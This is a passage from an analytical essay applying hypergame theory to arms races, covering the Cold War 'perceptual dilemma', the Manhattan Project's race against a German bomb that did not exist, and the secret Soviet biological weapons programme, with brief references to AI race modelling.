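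Balsgaard and Thomas Jensen model bargaining in which a state makes a demand of a rival without knowing how willing the rival is to fight. If the state knew for certain, it would never demand too much and there would be no war. But improving a poor estimate without making it perfect does not reliably lower the chance of war, and sometimes raises it.

Better observation does help against a rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider such an attacker facing a defender with stag hunt payoffs, where each knows the other's payoffs. If the defender sees every move correctly, the attacker holds back because it knows the defender will match any defection. If the defender sometimes misreads a peaceful move, the attacker cannot always hold back in equilibrium. A defender sure of the attacker's restraint would dismiss every alarm as false, and the attacker would then be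 free to defect.

The attacker therefore defects just often enough to leave the defender undecided whether to believe an alarm. With g and l at 0.5, that is about 9 percent of the time when the error rate is 10 percent, and 2 percent when it is 2 percent. A larger prize for attacking does not change how often the attacker defects, but it makes the defender retaliate more often. So the value of monitoring a rival's AI programme depends partly on whether the rival would race against a competitor it knew had stopped, which the monitoring cannot show.

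## The Cold War arms race: did each side mistake the other's preferences?

The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and game theorists usually modelled the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Peter Bennett and Malcolm Dando thought the arms race had many possible explanations, some of them incompatible. *The arms race as a hypergame* (1982) offered several simple models, each based on different perceptions that might explain the two countries' behaviour. Bennett and Dando considered the possibility that each side was arming mainly out of fear of the other, and asked why such a cycle of distrust is so hard to break. They argued that bad decisions come more often from asking the wrong question than from analysing it incompetently. For instance, a defence ministry might correctly calculate how many missiles it needs to deter an aggressor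 without asking whether its rival is an aggressor.

A build-up on both sides fits at least four accounts of what the players want, and each points to a different policy.

| Account of the race | What the players want | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each would exploit a disarmed rival, but prefers mutual disarmament to the race | A treaty with inspection and a quick response to cheating |
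| Mutual false suspicion | Each would disarm if the other did, but does not believe the other would | Evidence of peaceful intent, such as a unilateral cut |
| One aggressor | One side wants superiority, the other wants security | Deterrence, and caution about concessions |
| Domestic pressure | Weapons makers and armed services keep building whatever the rival does | Political control over the arms industry at home |

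A negotiator who misjudges the other side's preferences can make things worse. *Perceived Images*, a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), examined why arms control talks had achieved so little. It suggested that success depends on accurately understanding the other side's intentions, fears and interests.

### The perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Scott Plous argued in three papers that the superpowers falsely suspected each other. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, called their situation a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides see the payoffs differently and neither sees them correctly. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defined the dilemma by three conditions: both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms, and each believes the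 other would most like to arm alone.

With the ranks used for the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and the American rank first, Washington perceives this game:

| | Soviet Union disarms | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States disarms** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Washington has its own payoffs right and the Soviet ones wrong, and Moscow makes the same mistake about the American payoffs. As in any case of mutual false suspicion, both sides arm and neither sees anything that would correct its mistake.

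Plous's definition doesn't specify whether the rival is believed to prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or to prefer the race, as in a deadlock. Two American officials could both hold the false belief Plous describes and still disagree about treaties. The official who sees a prisoner's dilemma will support a treaty with good inspection, while the one who sees a deadlock will think Moscow would sign only to gain time.

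The label "perceptual dilemma" is also slightly misleading, because a side in this position has no dilemma of its own. It knows what it wants and what to do if the rival wants the same. Its only difficulty is a mistaken belief about what the rival wants, which it could in principle correct.

### Asking senators and stand-ins

Showing that the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma requires evidence of what each side wanted and what it thought the other wanted. In 1985 Plous used a survey of the United States Senate for the American side. He could not survey the Soviet leadership, so he used surrogates for the Soviet political elite. He also reviewed political declarations from both countries, and concluded that a perceptual dilemma may describe the arms race better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

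The declarations are the weakest part of this evidence. Both superpowers regularly said they wanted disarmament, but a government with prisoner's dilemma preferences would say the same thing and would hardly admit that it preferred superiority. Suppose an observer initially thinks a government is equally likely to have either set of preferences, and that a government that secretly wants superiority would still claim to prefer mutual disarmament above all 95 percent of the time. Hearing the claim lowers the probability that the government wants superiority from 50 percent to about 49.

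A survey is better evidence of preferences than government statements if its respondents are more candid. If half the senators who wanted superiority would say so on a questionnaire, a senator's answer that puts mutual disarmament first lowers the probability that he or she wanted superiority from 50 percent to 33. But senators who care about arms control may be more willing to answer a psychologist's questions about it, which would bias the sample toward them.

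Senators, however candid, did not decide how the United States would arm. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* (1982) reported that Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, berated Reagan administration officials at a Senate committee hearing, telling them they had had 467 days to do something about arms control and had produced nothing. The committee also questioned Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official who had suggested that the country could survive a nuclear war if enough people dug homemade shelters. If the administration's preferences differed from those of the senators questioning it, a survey of the Senate does not show the preferences of the people who made the decisions.

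The Senate's votes are no easier to interpret. In June 1985, according to a press clipping in the Reagan Library (1985), senators voted 57 to 38 against cutting more than $1 billion from a $3 billion request for missile defence. A senator who wanted superiority would vote that way, but so would one who ranked mutual disarmament first and believed that the Soviet Union would never disarm. The vote is strong evidence that most senators did not trust Moscow, but we can infer little from it about what they would have done if they had trusted it.

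The Soviet half of the survey has a further problem, because the stand-ins for Soviet leaders reported what outsiders think those leaders think. If outsiders misjudge Soviet preferences, which is the error Plous wanted to demonstrate, the stand-ins' answers may contain the same error.

Later surveys asked third parties to judge the superpowers' preferences. In 1993 Plous reported how members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated the preferences of American and Soviet leaders, and he took their answers as support for the perceptual dilemma. But when Australian researchers surveyed federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups around 1990, respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma. Many thought that both superpowers were aggressive and that a nuclear war was not unlikely.

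Neither result establishes what the leaders wanted. Outsiders who think both superpowers are aggressive may be right, or they may have heard each superpower's account of the other and believed both. In that case, a perceptual dilemma would look to them exactly like a prisoner's dilemma. The surveys show that it was far from obvious to informed people in a third country, including some legislators, which dilemma the superpowers faced.

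### Matching a rival and leading it

If the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma, one of them might escape by moving first. Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested this in an experiment with two games and two strategies. Some subjects played a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. In the Status Quo strategy, the other side matched the subject's behaviour. In the Disarmament Initiatives strategy, it cooperated unconditionally at first and then began matching.

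Status Quo sustained competitive behaviour, attitudes and emotions in both games. Disarmament Initiatives led to significantly more cooperation among subjects in the perceptual dilemma than among those in the prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs explain most of this. Copying the moves of a rival that expects defection confirms its expectation, while cooperating unconditionally shows it cooperation that its perceived game ruled out. Subjects with stag hunt preferences then gain by cooperating at once, but those with prisoner's dilemma preferences have a reason to cooperate only if they expect the other player to start copying their moves later.

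Parity was the declared aim of much Cold War policy, and in this experiment a strategy of pure matching kept the competition going even among people who had a better option. This suggests that reciprocity alone may not be a safe policy. But the experiment tests only a remedy. It cannot show which game the superpowers were in, because the experimenter decided which game each subject was in. The subjects also did not risk losing a country by cooperating too soon.

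That risk can be quantified with the payoffs from the model of mistrust, where mutual disarmament is worth 1 a round, the race 0 and disarming alone −0.5. Suppose a state disarms unconditionally for the first three of ten rounds and then matches its rival. If the rival has stag hunt preferences and joins in the second round, the state loses 0.5 once and gains 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 8.5. If the rival arms throughout, the state loses 1.5 over the first three rounds and then goes back to arming. Trying has a higher expected payoff than continuing the race as long as the state thinks the chance of a hostile rival is below 85 percent.

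| Initiative | Loss per round of disarming alone | Highest chance of a hostile rival at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, then matching | 0.5 | 85% |
| All ten rounds | 0.5 | 63% |
| Three rounds, then matching | 4 | 29% |

In 1993 Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. The time limit keeps the loss from the first initiative small, but it can also be too short. If a peaceful rival needs to see four rounds of restraint before it believes in them, a three-round initiative lowers the state's payoff by 1.5 and achieves nothing, and the state will wrongly conclude that the rival was hostile all along.

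### What Soviet officials said afterwards

After the Cold War, researchers could question people who had planned for the Soviet side. The BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former senior Soviet officers, analysts and weapons designers and finished its study in 1995. John Hines, who directed the work, also drew on it for his doctoral thesis. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compares the Soviet testimony with declassified American intelligence estimates and with interviews of American officials from the same period. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government documents, published the BDM study with a summary, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

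These interviews support Plous most clearly on what Moscow believed about Washington. Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. One reason was that satellite photographs showed American missile silos with fairly weak protection, grouped close to one another and to their launch control centre. Missiles that could not survive an attack seemed useful only if fired first, so the high command concluded that they were first-strike weapons. The photographs were accurate, but they could not show why the Americans had built the silos that way.

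The Soviet fear was partly justified. American nuclear war plans of the early 1960s included an option to strike first if intelligence gave unmistakable warning of an impending attack. Soviet commanders wanted a similar option because they expected an American surprise attack and doubted that they could retaliate after one. Each side meant its plan as a response to the other's aggression, and each would probably have been frightened to learn the details of the other's plan. MIT Media Lab's *A perilous sense of security*, an American anti-nuclear essay, asked its readers to give up their sense of "aggrieved innocence" and recognise how far American fears and strength had driven the race.

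The BDM analysts concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much Soviet leaders were deterred. In 1968 a Defence Ministry study showed that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. During an exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. According to a general who was present, Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise. In 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic.

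American analysts also made an error in the opposite direction. They came to play down the probability of a Soviet pre-emptive strike, although the Soviet leadership had not ruled one out. In a crisis, an American president who thought the Soviet Union was aggressive but unlikely to strike pre-emptively might have raised the alert level to deter it. That could have convinced Soviet leaders that the attack they feared had begun.

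### Did the Soviet Union want superiority?

The interviews offer less support for Plous's account of Soviet preferences. Soviet planners did strive for superiority, especially in the number of intercontinental missiles. They said this was because the United States was trying to keep its lead, and failing to overtake it would leave a serious gap. Even when they had more of these missiles than the Americans, they did not feel secure.

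A build-up like this fits both stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma preferences. After a defeat, officials who had wanted superiority would have good reason to remember acting out of fear. Burr and Savranskaya note that time and selective recall distort oral history. They also suggest asking the surviving officials whether they had ever considered how the Soviet posture looked from Washington. If none had, they were at the first hypergame level.

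The case for purely defensive motives is weaker outside nuclear weapons. The Soviet General Staff relied on conventional superiority in Europe, which it thought could win a war there without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also continued its secret germ weapons programme after the United States had renounced such weapons.

American hawks had long argued that the Soviet Union wanted superiority for its own sake. In 1976 the Ford administration allowed an outside panel, known as Team B, to reassess Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. According to *From the Archives* (2025), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sympathetic to the panel, Team B faulted the CIA for "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet planners reasoned as Americans did. In hypergame terms, Team B was accusing the CIA of false trust.

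This was a sound warning about method, but the panel's chairman, the historian Richard Pipes, went further. He argued in the late 1970s that the Soviet leadership did not regard nuclear war as mutual suicide and thought that the better-prepared country could win it. Pipes was right that Moscow sought more missiles, but Burr and Savranskaya find that the interviews contradict his account of the leadership's thinking. Soviet ideology held that the country could survive a nuclear war, but nobody in the leadership believed it.

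Whether American forecasts of Soviet forces were accurate is a separate question from whether each side mistook the other's preferences, though writers often mix the two. During the 1970s debates over arms limitation treaties, an essay in The New York Review of Books blamed much of the race on officials who treated worst-case predictions as probable. Its main example was a false alarm, from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, that the Soviet Union was building vast missile defences. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, denied that systematic overestimates of Soviet forces had driven the American build-up. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with him that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but accepted that each country watched the other's programmes almost desperately.

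Wohlstetter's argument, even if entirely right, is about how many weapons the Soviet Union had. Plous's theory depends only on governments misjudging why a rival built its missiles, and they can do that even if they count the missiles correctly or undercount them.

The interviews also pose a problem for any theory that treats the Soviet Union as one player. According to the BDM account, Brezhnev became inactive after a stroke in 1976, and decisions on strategic forces passed to the missile industry. Design bureaus competed to build several missiles for the same job. The industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for, and when some officials wanted to cut the number of missiles, its representatives objected that this would cause unemployment. When Dmitri Ustinov, who came from the defence industry, became defence minister, General Makhmut Gareev thought the enemy had taken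 over the armed forces.

If this is right, American officials correctly expected the Soviet Union to go on building missiles whatever the United States did, but they mistook the reason. The buildup came from an uncontrolled industry and had little to do with a wish to dominate. An American cut in the late 1970s might have gone unmatched even if Brezhnev ranked mutual disarmament first. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not entirely persuaded that the industrialists had so much influence.

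### A suspicion that had once been true

By 1993 Plous had narrowed his claim. He accepted that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and argued that the perceptual dilemma described the more recent arms race.

The race for the hydrogen bomb fits the older description fairly well. Soviet scientists knew such a bomb might be possible from their own work, from the spy Klaus Fuchs and from American public statements. An essay on the hydrogen bomb decisions in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that Stalin or his scientists hesitated. The Soviet Union would probably have gone ahead even if the United States had refrained.

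Even here, Soviet leaders misread an American move. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the material from Fuchs was so elaborate that they took it as proof of an intensive American effort and strengthened their own. They set up a new team that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who joined the weapons programme in 1948. President Truman did not order an all-out American effort until March 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, so Soviet leaders were responding to a crash programme that began about two years later. Their mistake may have changed the timing of the Soviet bomb more than the decision to build it.

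Beliefs formed in this period lasted. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, reports that by mid-1946 American policymakers and intelligence officials fully agreed that Stalin and his colleagues believed in a historically destined conflict with the West. Even if that was accurate, superiority lost value as both sides acquired enough weapons to destroy each other, and at some point both may have come to rank mutual restraint above it. In the terms of RAND's model of the AGI race, c would then have exceeded the speed gain.

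Neither side would easily have noticed the other's change of mind. The 1968 study that found nuclear war unwinnable was secret, while the public doctrine still allowed for a Soviet victory, so an American who read the doctrine carefully would have thought the Soviet leadership still believed victory was possible. A suspicion that was accurate at first could therefore have become false without any change in the evidence the suspicious side could see. This timing is speculative, but it would reconcile Plous's two claims without assuming that either side misjudged the other at the outset.

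The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 shows how little the two sides trusted restraint. The Soviet Union announced a temporary halt to its tests that year, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, and for a time neither superpower tested. In July 1961 Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting that he was ending the moratorium. Sakharov alone objected openly, saying that new tests would yield little technically and damage international security. Khrushchev replied that the tests were needed to show that the Americans could not intimidate the Soviet Union, as von Hippel (2017) recounts. The Soviet Union then exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful ever tested. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both countries, they agreed to ban atmospheric tests.

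### Gorbachev's initiatives

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, came closest to trying Plous's strategy on a real rival. The physicist Frank von Hippel worked with some of Gorbachev's advisers, and *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) describes the group devising ways to end the nuclear arms race, including *glasnost*, a policy of openness. Openness matters to the theory because a unilateral step can change a rival's beliefs only if the rival can see it and believes what it sees.

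Gorbachev's first large step was a unilateral halt to nuclear tests in August 1985. It had a time limit, which he extended repeatedly, so it closely matched the specification Plous later gave. The United States went on testing, and American officials dismissed the halt as propaganda. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Defenders of the perceptual dilemma can say that the Soviet test halt was too weak a signal under the theory of reassurance, because an aggressor with a large arsenal loses little by not testing for a year and a half. But the Reagan administration also said that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence. If that was its real position, it preferred testing to a mutual halt, so its preferences on this one issue didn't fit Plous's first condition, and better information about Soviet intentions would not have changed its choice.

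Gorbachev at first refused to reduce nuclear weapons unless the United States limited its missile defence programme. An article in Physics Today describes how Sakharov, by then a dissident, helped to separate the two issues. In December 1987 the superpowers signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and allow inspectors on each other's territory. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return, and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

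These steps required sacrifices that an aggressor would have been unlikely to make. American policy changed slowly. The incoming George H. W. Bush administration spent the first months of 1989 reviewing whether to trust the new Soviet policy, and treaties on conventional forces and long-range nuclear weapons followed in 1990 and 1991. *The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation* may help to explain the delay. People in groups whose members like each other usually expect favours to be returned, but between adversaries the result depends on how the receiver interprets the initiative.

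So the United States eventually answered cooperation with cooperation, as Plous's theory predicts. Plous also claims that the Soviet Union already preferred mutual disarmament to any other outcome before Gorbachev took power, but Gorbachev's initiatives are poor evidence for that. He had his own reason to disarm, because the arms race stood in the way of reforming the Soviet economy and integrating it into the world's. He may have valued disarmament more than his predecessors did, in which case he changed the Soviet side's preferences and the Americans were right to distrust Brezhnev. A hawk can add that the Soviet Union made most of the concessions because it could no longer afford to compete.

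The last exchange of the Cold War is easier to interpret, because the Americans moved first. In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons around the world, without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. If the United States had wanted above all to be armed alone, it would have had little reason to make this offer when its rival was close to collapse. But the offer also gave up less than usual, because the Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe and the weapons had lost most of their purpose. American officials' greater fear was that a disintegrating Soviet state would lose control of its own weapons.

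## Arming against a rival that was not racing: the German bomb and Soviet germ weapons

How badly the superpowers misjudged each other's aims is still uncertain. Two other weapons programmes are a better test, because investigators eventually learned what the rival had been doing. The Manhattan Project, which some Americans now propose as a model for building AGI, began as a race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was not seriously trying to build one. In the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had shut down its own.

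### The case for a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible. His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and that scientists at a Berlin institute were repeating American work on uranium (Einstein, 1939). The son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry was attached to that institute, which Einstein thought might explain the halt in sales.

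This was evidence of interest in uranium rather than of a bomb programme, but more reasons for concern followed. HistoryNet recounts that Germany was known to have started its uranium research two years before the Americans. When Allied commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which one kind of reactor uses, Germany quickly rebuilt it.

On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that American scientists' fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research. Compton argued that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs were due. Compton had no access to intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans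 saw the same game he did.

Compton was right that German scientists had recognized the same possibilities at the same time, but wrong about their conclusions. They judged a bomb to be harder and riskier to build than the Americans did. In 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the German army gave the project low priority. The Germans thought a bomb would take an immense effort and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. They continued with a modest reactor programme.

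The Allies had good reason to fear what Hitler would do with a bomb, but they were wrong about what his scientists were building. This differs from the three mismatches in the earlier payoff examples, which all involve a mistake about a rival's preferences. The Germans' mistake was closer to the French one of 1940, because they dismissed a move that their enemy was about to make. They escaped the consequences only because they surrendered before the first American bomb was ready.

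### How the belief gave way

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist at the scientific publisher Springer, was a British source inside Germany. British officers could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent physicist still working in Germany, and they saw no sign of the industrial plants a bomb would need.

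General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to treat this as final. He wrote that the evidence was "indirect and negative" and that someone first had to explain away the German scientists' early interest and the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

Groves's caution was defensible up to a point. Suppose he began by giving even odds that Germany had a serious programme, and thought an intelligence search would miss such a programme 20 percent of the time. One search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 17 percent, a second independent search lowers it to 4 percent, and a third to 0.8 percent. If a German bomb would be 100 times as bad as racing needlessly, it makes sense to keep racing until the probability falls below 1 percent, which takes all three searches. If it would be 10,000 times as bad,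 six searches are needed. Someone who thinks the loss would be unlimited will never have enough evidence to stop. Wellerstein observes that Groves found the prospect of a German bomb so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything.

Other officials changed their minds sooner. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told selected congressmen that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that the country had been in a serious race early in the effort. By then, as Wellerstein notes, officials were using the German threat to justify what they had already done.

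The strongest evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize documents, laboratories and scientists. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading physicists at the university. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from interviews, tests of river water and papers found there that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later claim that the Strasbourg documents were "irrefutable". At the time he was less sure and wanted further confirmation. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

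### Why the project continued

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had come to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, to prevent Germany from using one. He had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation, as he wrote in a 1985 memoir that Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving Manhatten Project*. He never imagined using it, even against Germany. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, as Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*. He asked to leave late that year, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

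No other scientist at Los Alamos left for this reason. Rotblat says that others who had joined because of Germany most often said they stayed to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat was writing 40 years later, and Wellerstein points to a biography that discusses other possible reasons for his departure.

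Rotblat and Groves can be described as two players with different preferences who made the same move, working on the bomb, while both thought Germany might be racing. Rotblat had something like the stag hunt order. He wanted a bomb if Germany was building one, but preferred that nobody have one. Groves wanted the bomb whether or not Germany was building one, as a player with the prisoner's dilemma order would. Once they stopped believing that Germany might be racing, Rotblat no longer had a reason to continue, but Groves still did.

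They also disagreed about who was in the game. Rotblat thought the rival was Germany. Groves saw the Soviet Union as a rival too, and senior officials had been considering Japan since at least June 1943, when Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they were thinking of using the bomb against Japan. The game therefore did not end for the people in charge when Germany was no longer an opponent. Szilard, whose fear of Germany had helped start the project, petitioned against the course it had taken. According to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*, the petition went unheeded and the United States dropped the bombs on two Japanese cities.

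Correcting the false belief might have mattered more in 1942, when the German threat was the main argument for building production plants. By late 1944 the government had built the plants and had another use for the bomb. A programme started out of fear of a rival can stop depending on that fear before anyone shows it was unfounded.

### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Over the following years the government destroyed its stocks and began converting its facilities to civilian research. Britain proposed a worldwide treaty against such weapons, with a draft that banned research on them and provided for inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's testimony to Congress (2014), explains that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions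 from the final text. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. A new organization called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, ran much of the work. Its scientists used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria and viruses that could resist antibiotics and evade vaccines, but the Soviet stockpiles still consisted of natural strains when the Cold War ended. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, among them seven or eight plants that could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

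In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Ken Alibek, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, describes a 1988 meeting about arming Soviet SS-18 intercontinental missiles with anthrax and other agents. In slides for a talk at the University of Maryland's security studies centre (CISSM, 2013), Leitenberg denies that such a missile weapon existed and says Alibek did not mention it when American officials debriefed him. Leitenberg also says Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska.

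The United States had much less at stake in the treaty than this programme suggests. American officials had decided that biological weapons were not militarily useful, and they had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. They preferred to give up germ weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so they could do it before there was a treaty. Jervis thought a state that can survive being cheated does not need to be as sure of its rival, which may help to explain why Washington accepted a treaty it had no way to check. Misplaced trust left the NATO countries poorly defended against the weapons that Soviet scientists were developing.

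### Did Soviet officials think the Americans were cheating?

The Soviet programme could have been a response to a false suspicion that the American renunciation was a trick. Leitenberg and the biologist Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the programme. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that all those who had worked in the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the United States was still developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought the briefings crude, and Leitenberg adds in his CISSM slides that the KGB never presented any evidence.

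In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that the U.S. government was turning over to cancer research. Conversion had hardly begun, so the building was much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial, and a reporter from *Science* wondered whether the delegation suspected that the weapons work was continuing somewhere else.

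American publications could also feed the suspicion. In 1970 an American army journal for senior officers ran an article about weapons that would affect only certain races. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers would have read it as a sign of official approval, because that is what publication would have meant in the Soviet Union. But he thinks senior intelligence officers must have known from their raw reports that the American programme had ended, and may not have passed this on. He is inferring this, since the Soviet military's records of the programme are still secret.

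Statements by Soviet officials are especially weak evidence here because the Soviet government had been fabricating accusations of American germ warfare since 1949, most famously about the Korean War. Central Committee documents from 1953 show that Soviet leaders knew those charges were false.

### The American deception

The United States gave Soviet intelligence cause for suspicion. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the Army used double agents to mislead Soviet scientists about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, the agents also passed on the false message that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological programme. In *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000), named after one of these agents, the Soviet intelligence officer Dmitri Polyakov, Garthoff asked whether the deception had backfired. The White House learned of the message in 1971 and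 had it stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg doesn't know whether the agents sent anything to correct the impression.

In 2012 the two historians called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their germ weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also thought it might have caused a large expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both views could be right, because the deception could have enlarged the anthrax programme without influencing that decision.

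Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers, none of which mention the deception. But the papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971. If the deception had a 50 percent chance of having mattered, and the papers had a 30 percent chance of mentioning it if it did, then finding no mention lowers the 50 percent only to about 41 percent. The interviews are stronger evidence, because no informant had heard of the deception, but few people had clearance to know how the Politburo reached its decision.

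The false message reached Moscow between late 1969 and mid-1971, just as Soviet officials were deciding whether to expand their germ weapons program. But scientists and generals were also giving them other reasons to expand it, so the timing doesn't establish whether the message influenced their decision.

### Other reasons for the expansion

The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, wanted money for molecular biology. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after Stalin and Khrushchev backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memo arguing that the country needed genetic engineering for biological weapons. He reportedly modelled it on a physicist's letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. He also reportedly told colleagues that the Central Committee would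 not fund ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas can't vouch for the remark.

His chief ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military side of the programme since 1954. Many officers thought the programme ineffective and unnecessary in a nuclear age. The possibility that the Americans were using genetic engineering to make new weapons helped Smirnov answer them, whether or not he believed it. Few people in the government had the information to dispute the claim.

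The Soviet armed forces had their own reasons for wanting germ weapons. They generally tried to copy new American technology, and after the border clashes of 1969 they feared a war with China, whose population was far larger. Many of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought that China was the intended target. If they were right, even an accurate view of the United States would not have removed this motive.

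The treaty also gave Soviet officials an opportunity to gain an advantage that nobody else had, because the Americans had withdrawn and the officials could expect to keep their own programme secret. In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would "string along with the capitalists for a while" but continue its military programmes. The remark is second-hand and comes from a hostile period, but it fits what the government did.

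### Which hypergame was it?

At least three combinations of preference and belief would have led Soviet leaders to sign the treaty and expand the programme.

| What Soviet leaders preferred | What they believed about the United States | Resulting mismatch | Would proof of American restraint have changed their choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret advantage over mutual restraint | It had stopped | False trust on the American side | No |
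| A secret advantage over mutual restraint | It was cheating | A false belief with no effect on the choice | No |
| Mutual restraint over a secret advantage | It was cheating | One-sided false suspicion | Yes |

The last row is the least likely to describe the leadership. A state that fears a germ attack would want its enemy to know that it could reply in kind, but the Soviet Union hid its weapons and so, as Zilinskas observes, gave up their value as a deterrent. Soviet leaders also agreed to a treaty without inspections, which they could have demanded if they had sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating.

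The last row may accurately describe many lower-ranking people. Military scientists knew about the treaty and had heard that the Americans were breaking it. A scientist who believed this and would otherwise have preferred a ban was in the same position as Rotblat in 1943, except that Rotblat eventually learned the truth.

As with Soviet missiles, several groups with different aims shaped the decision. Ovchinnikov was competing for research funds, Smirnov was defending his programme, and the General Staff was planning for wars with NATO and China. The claim that the Americans were cheating helped all of them, whether or not they believed it.

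### What the discovery changed

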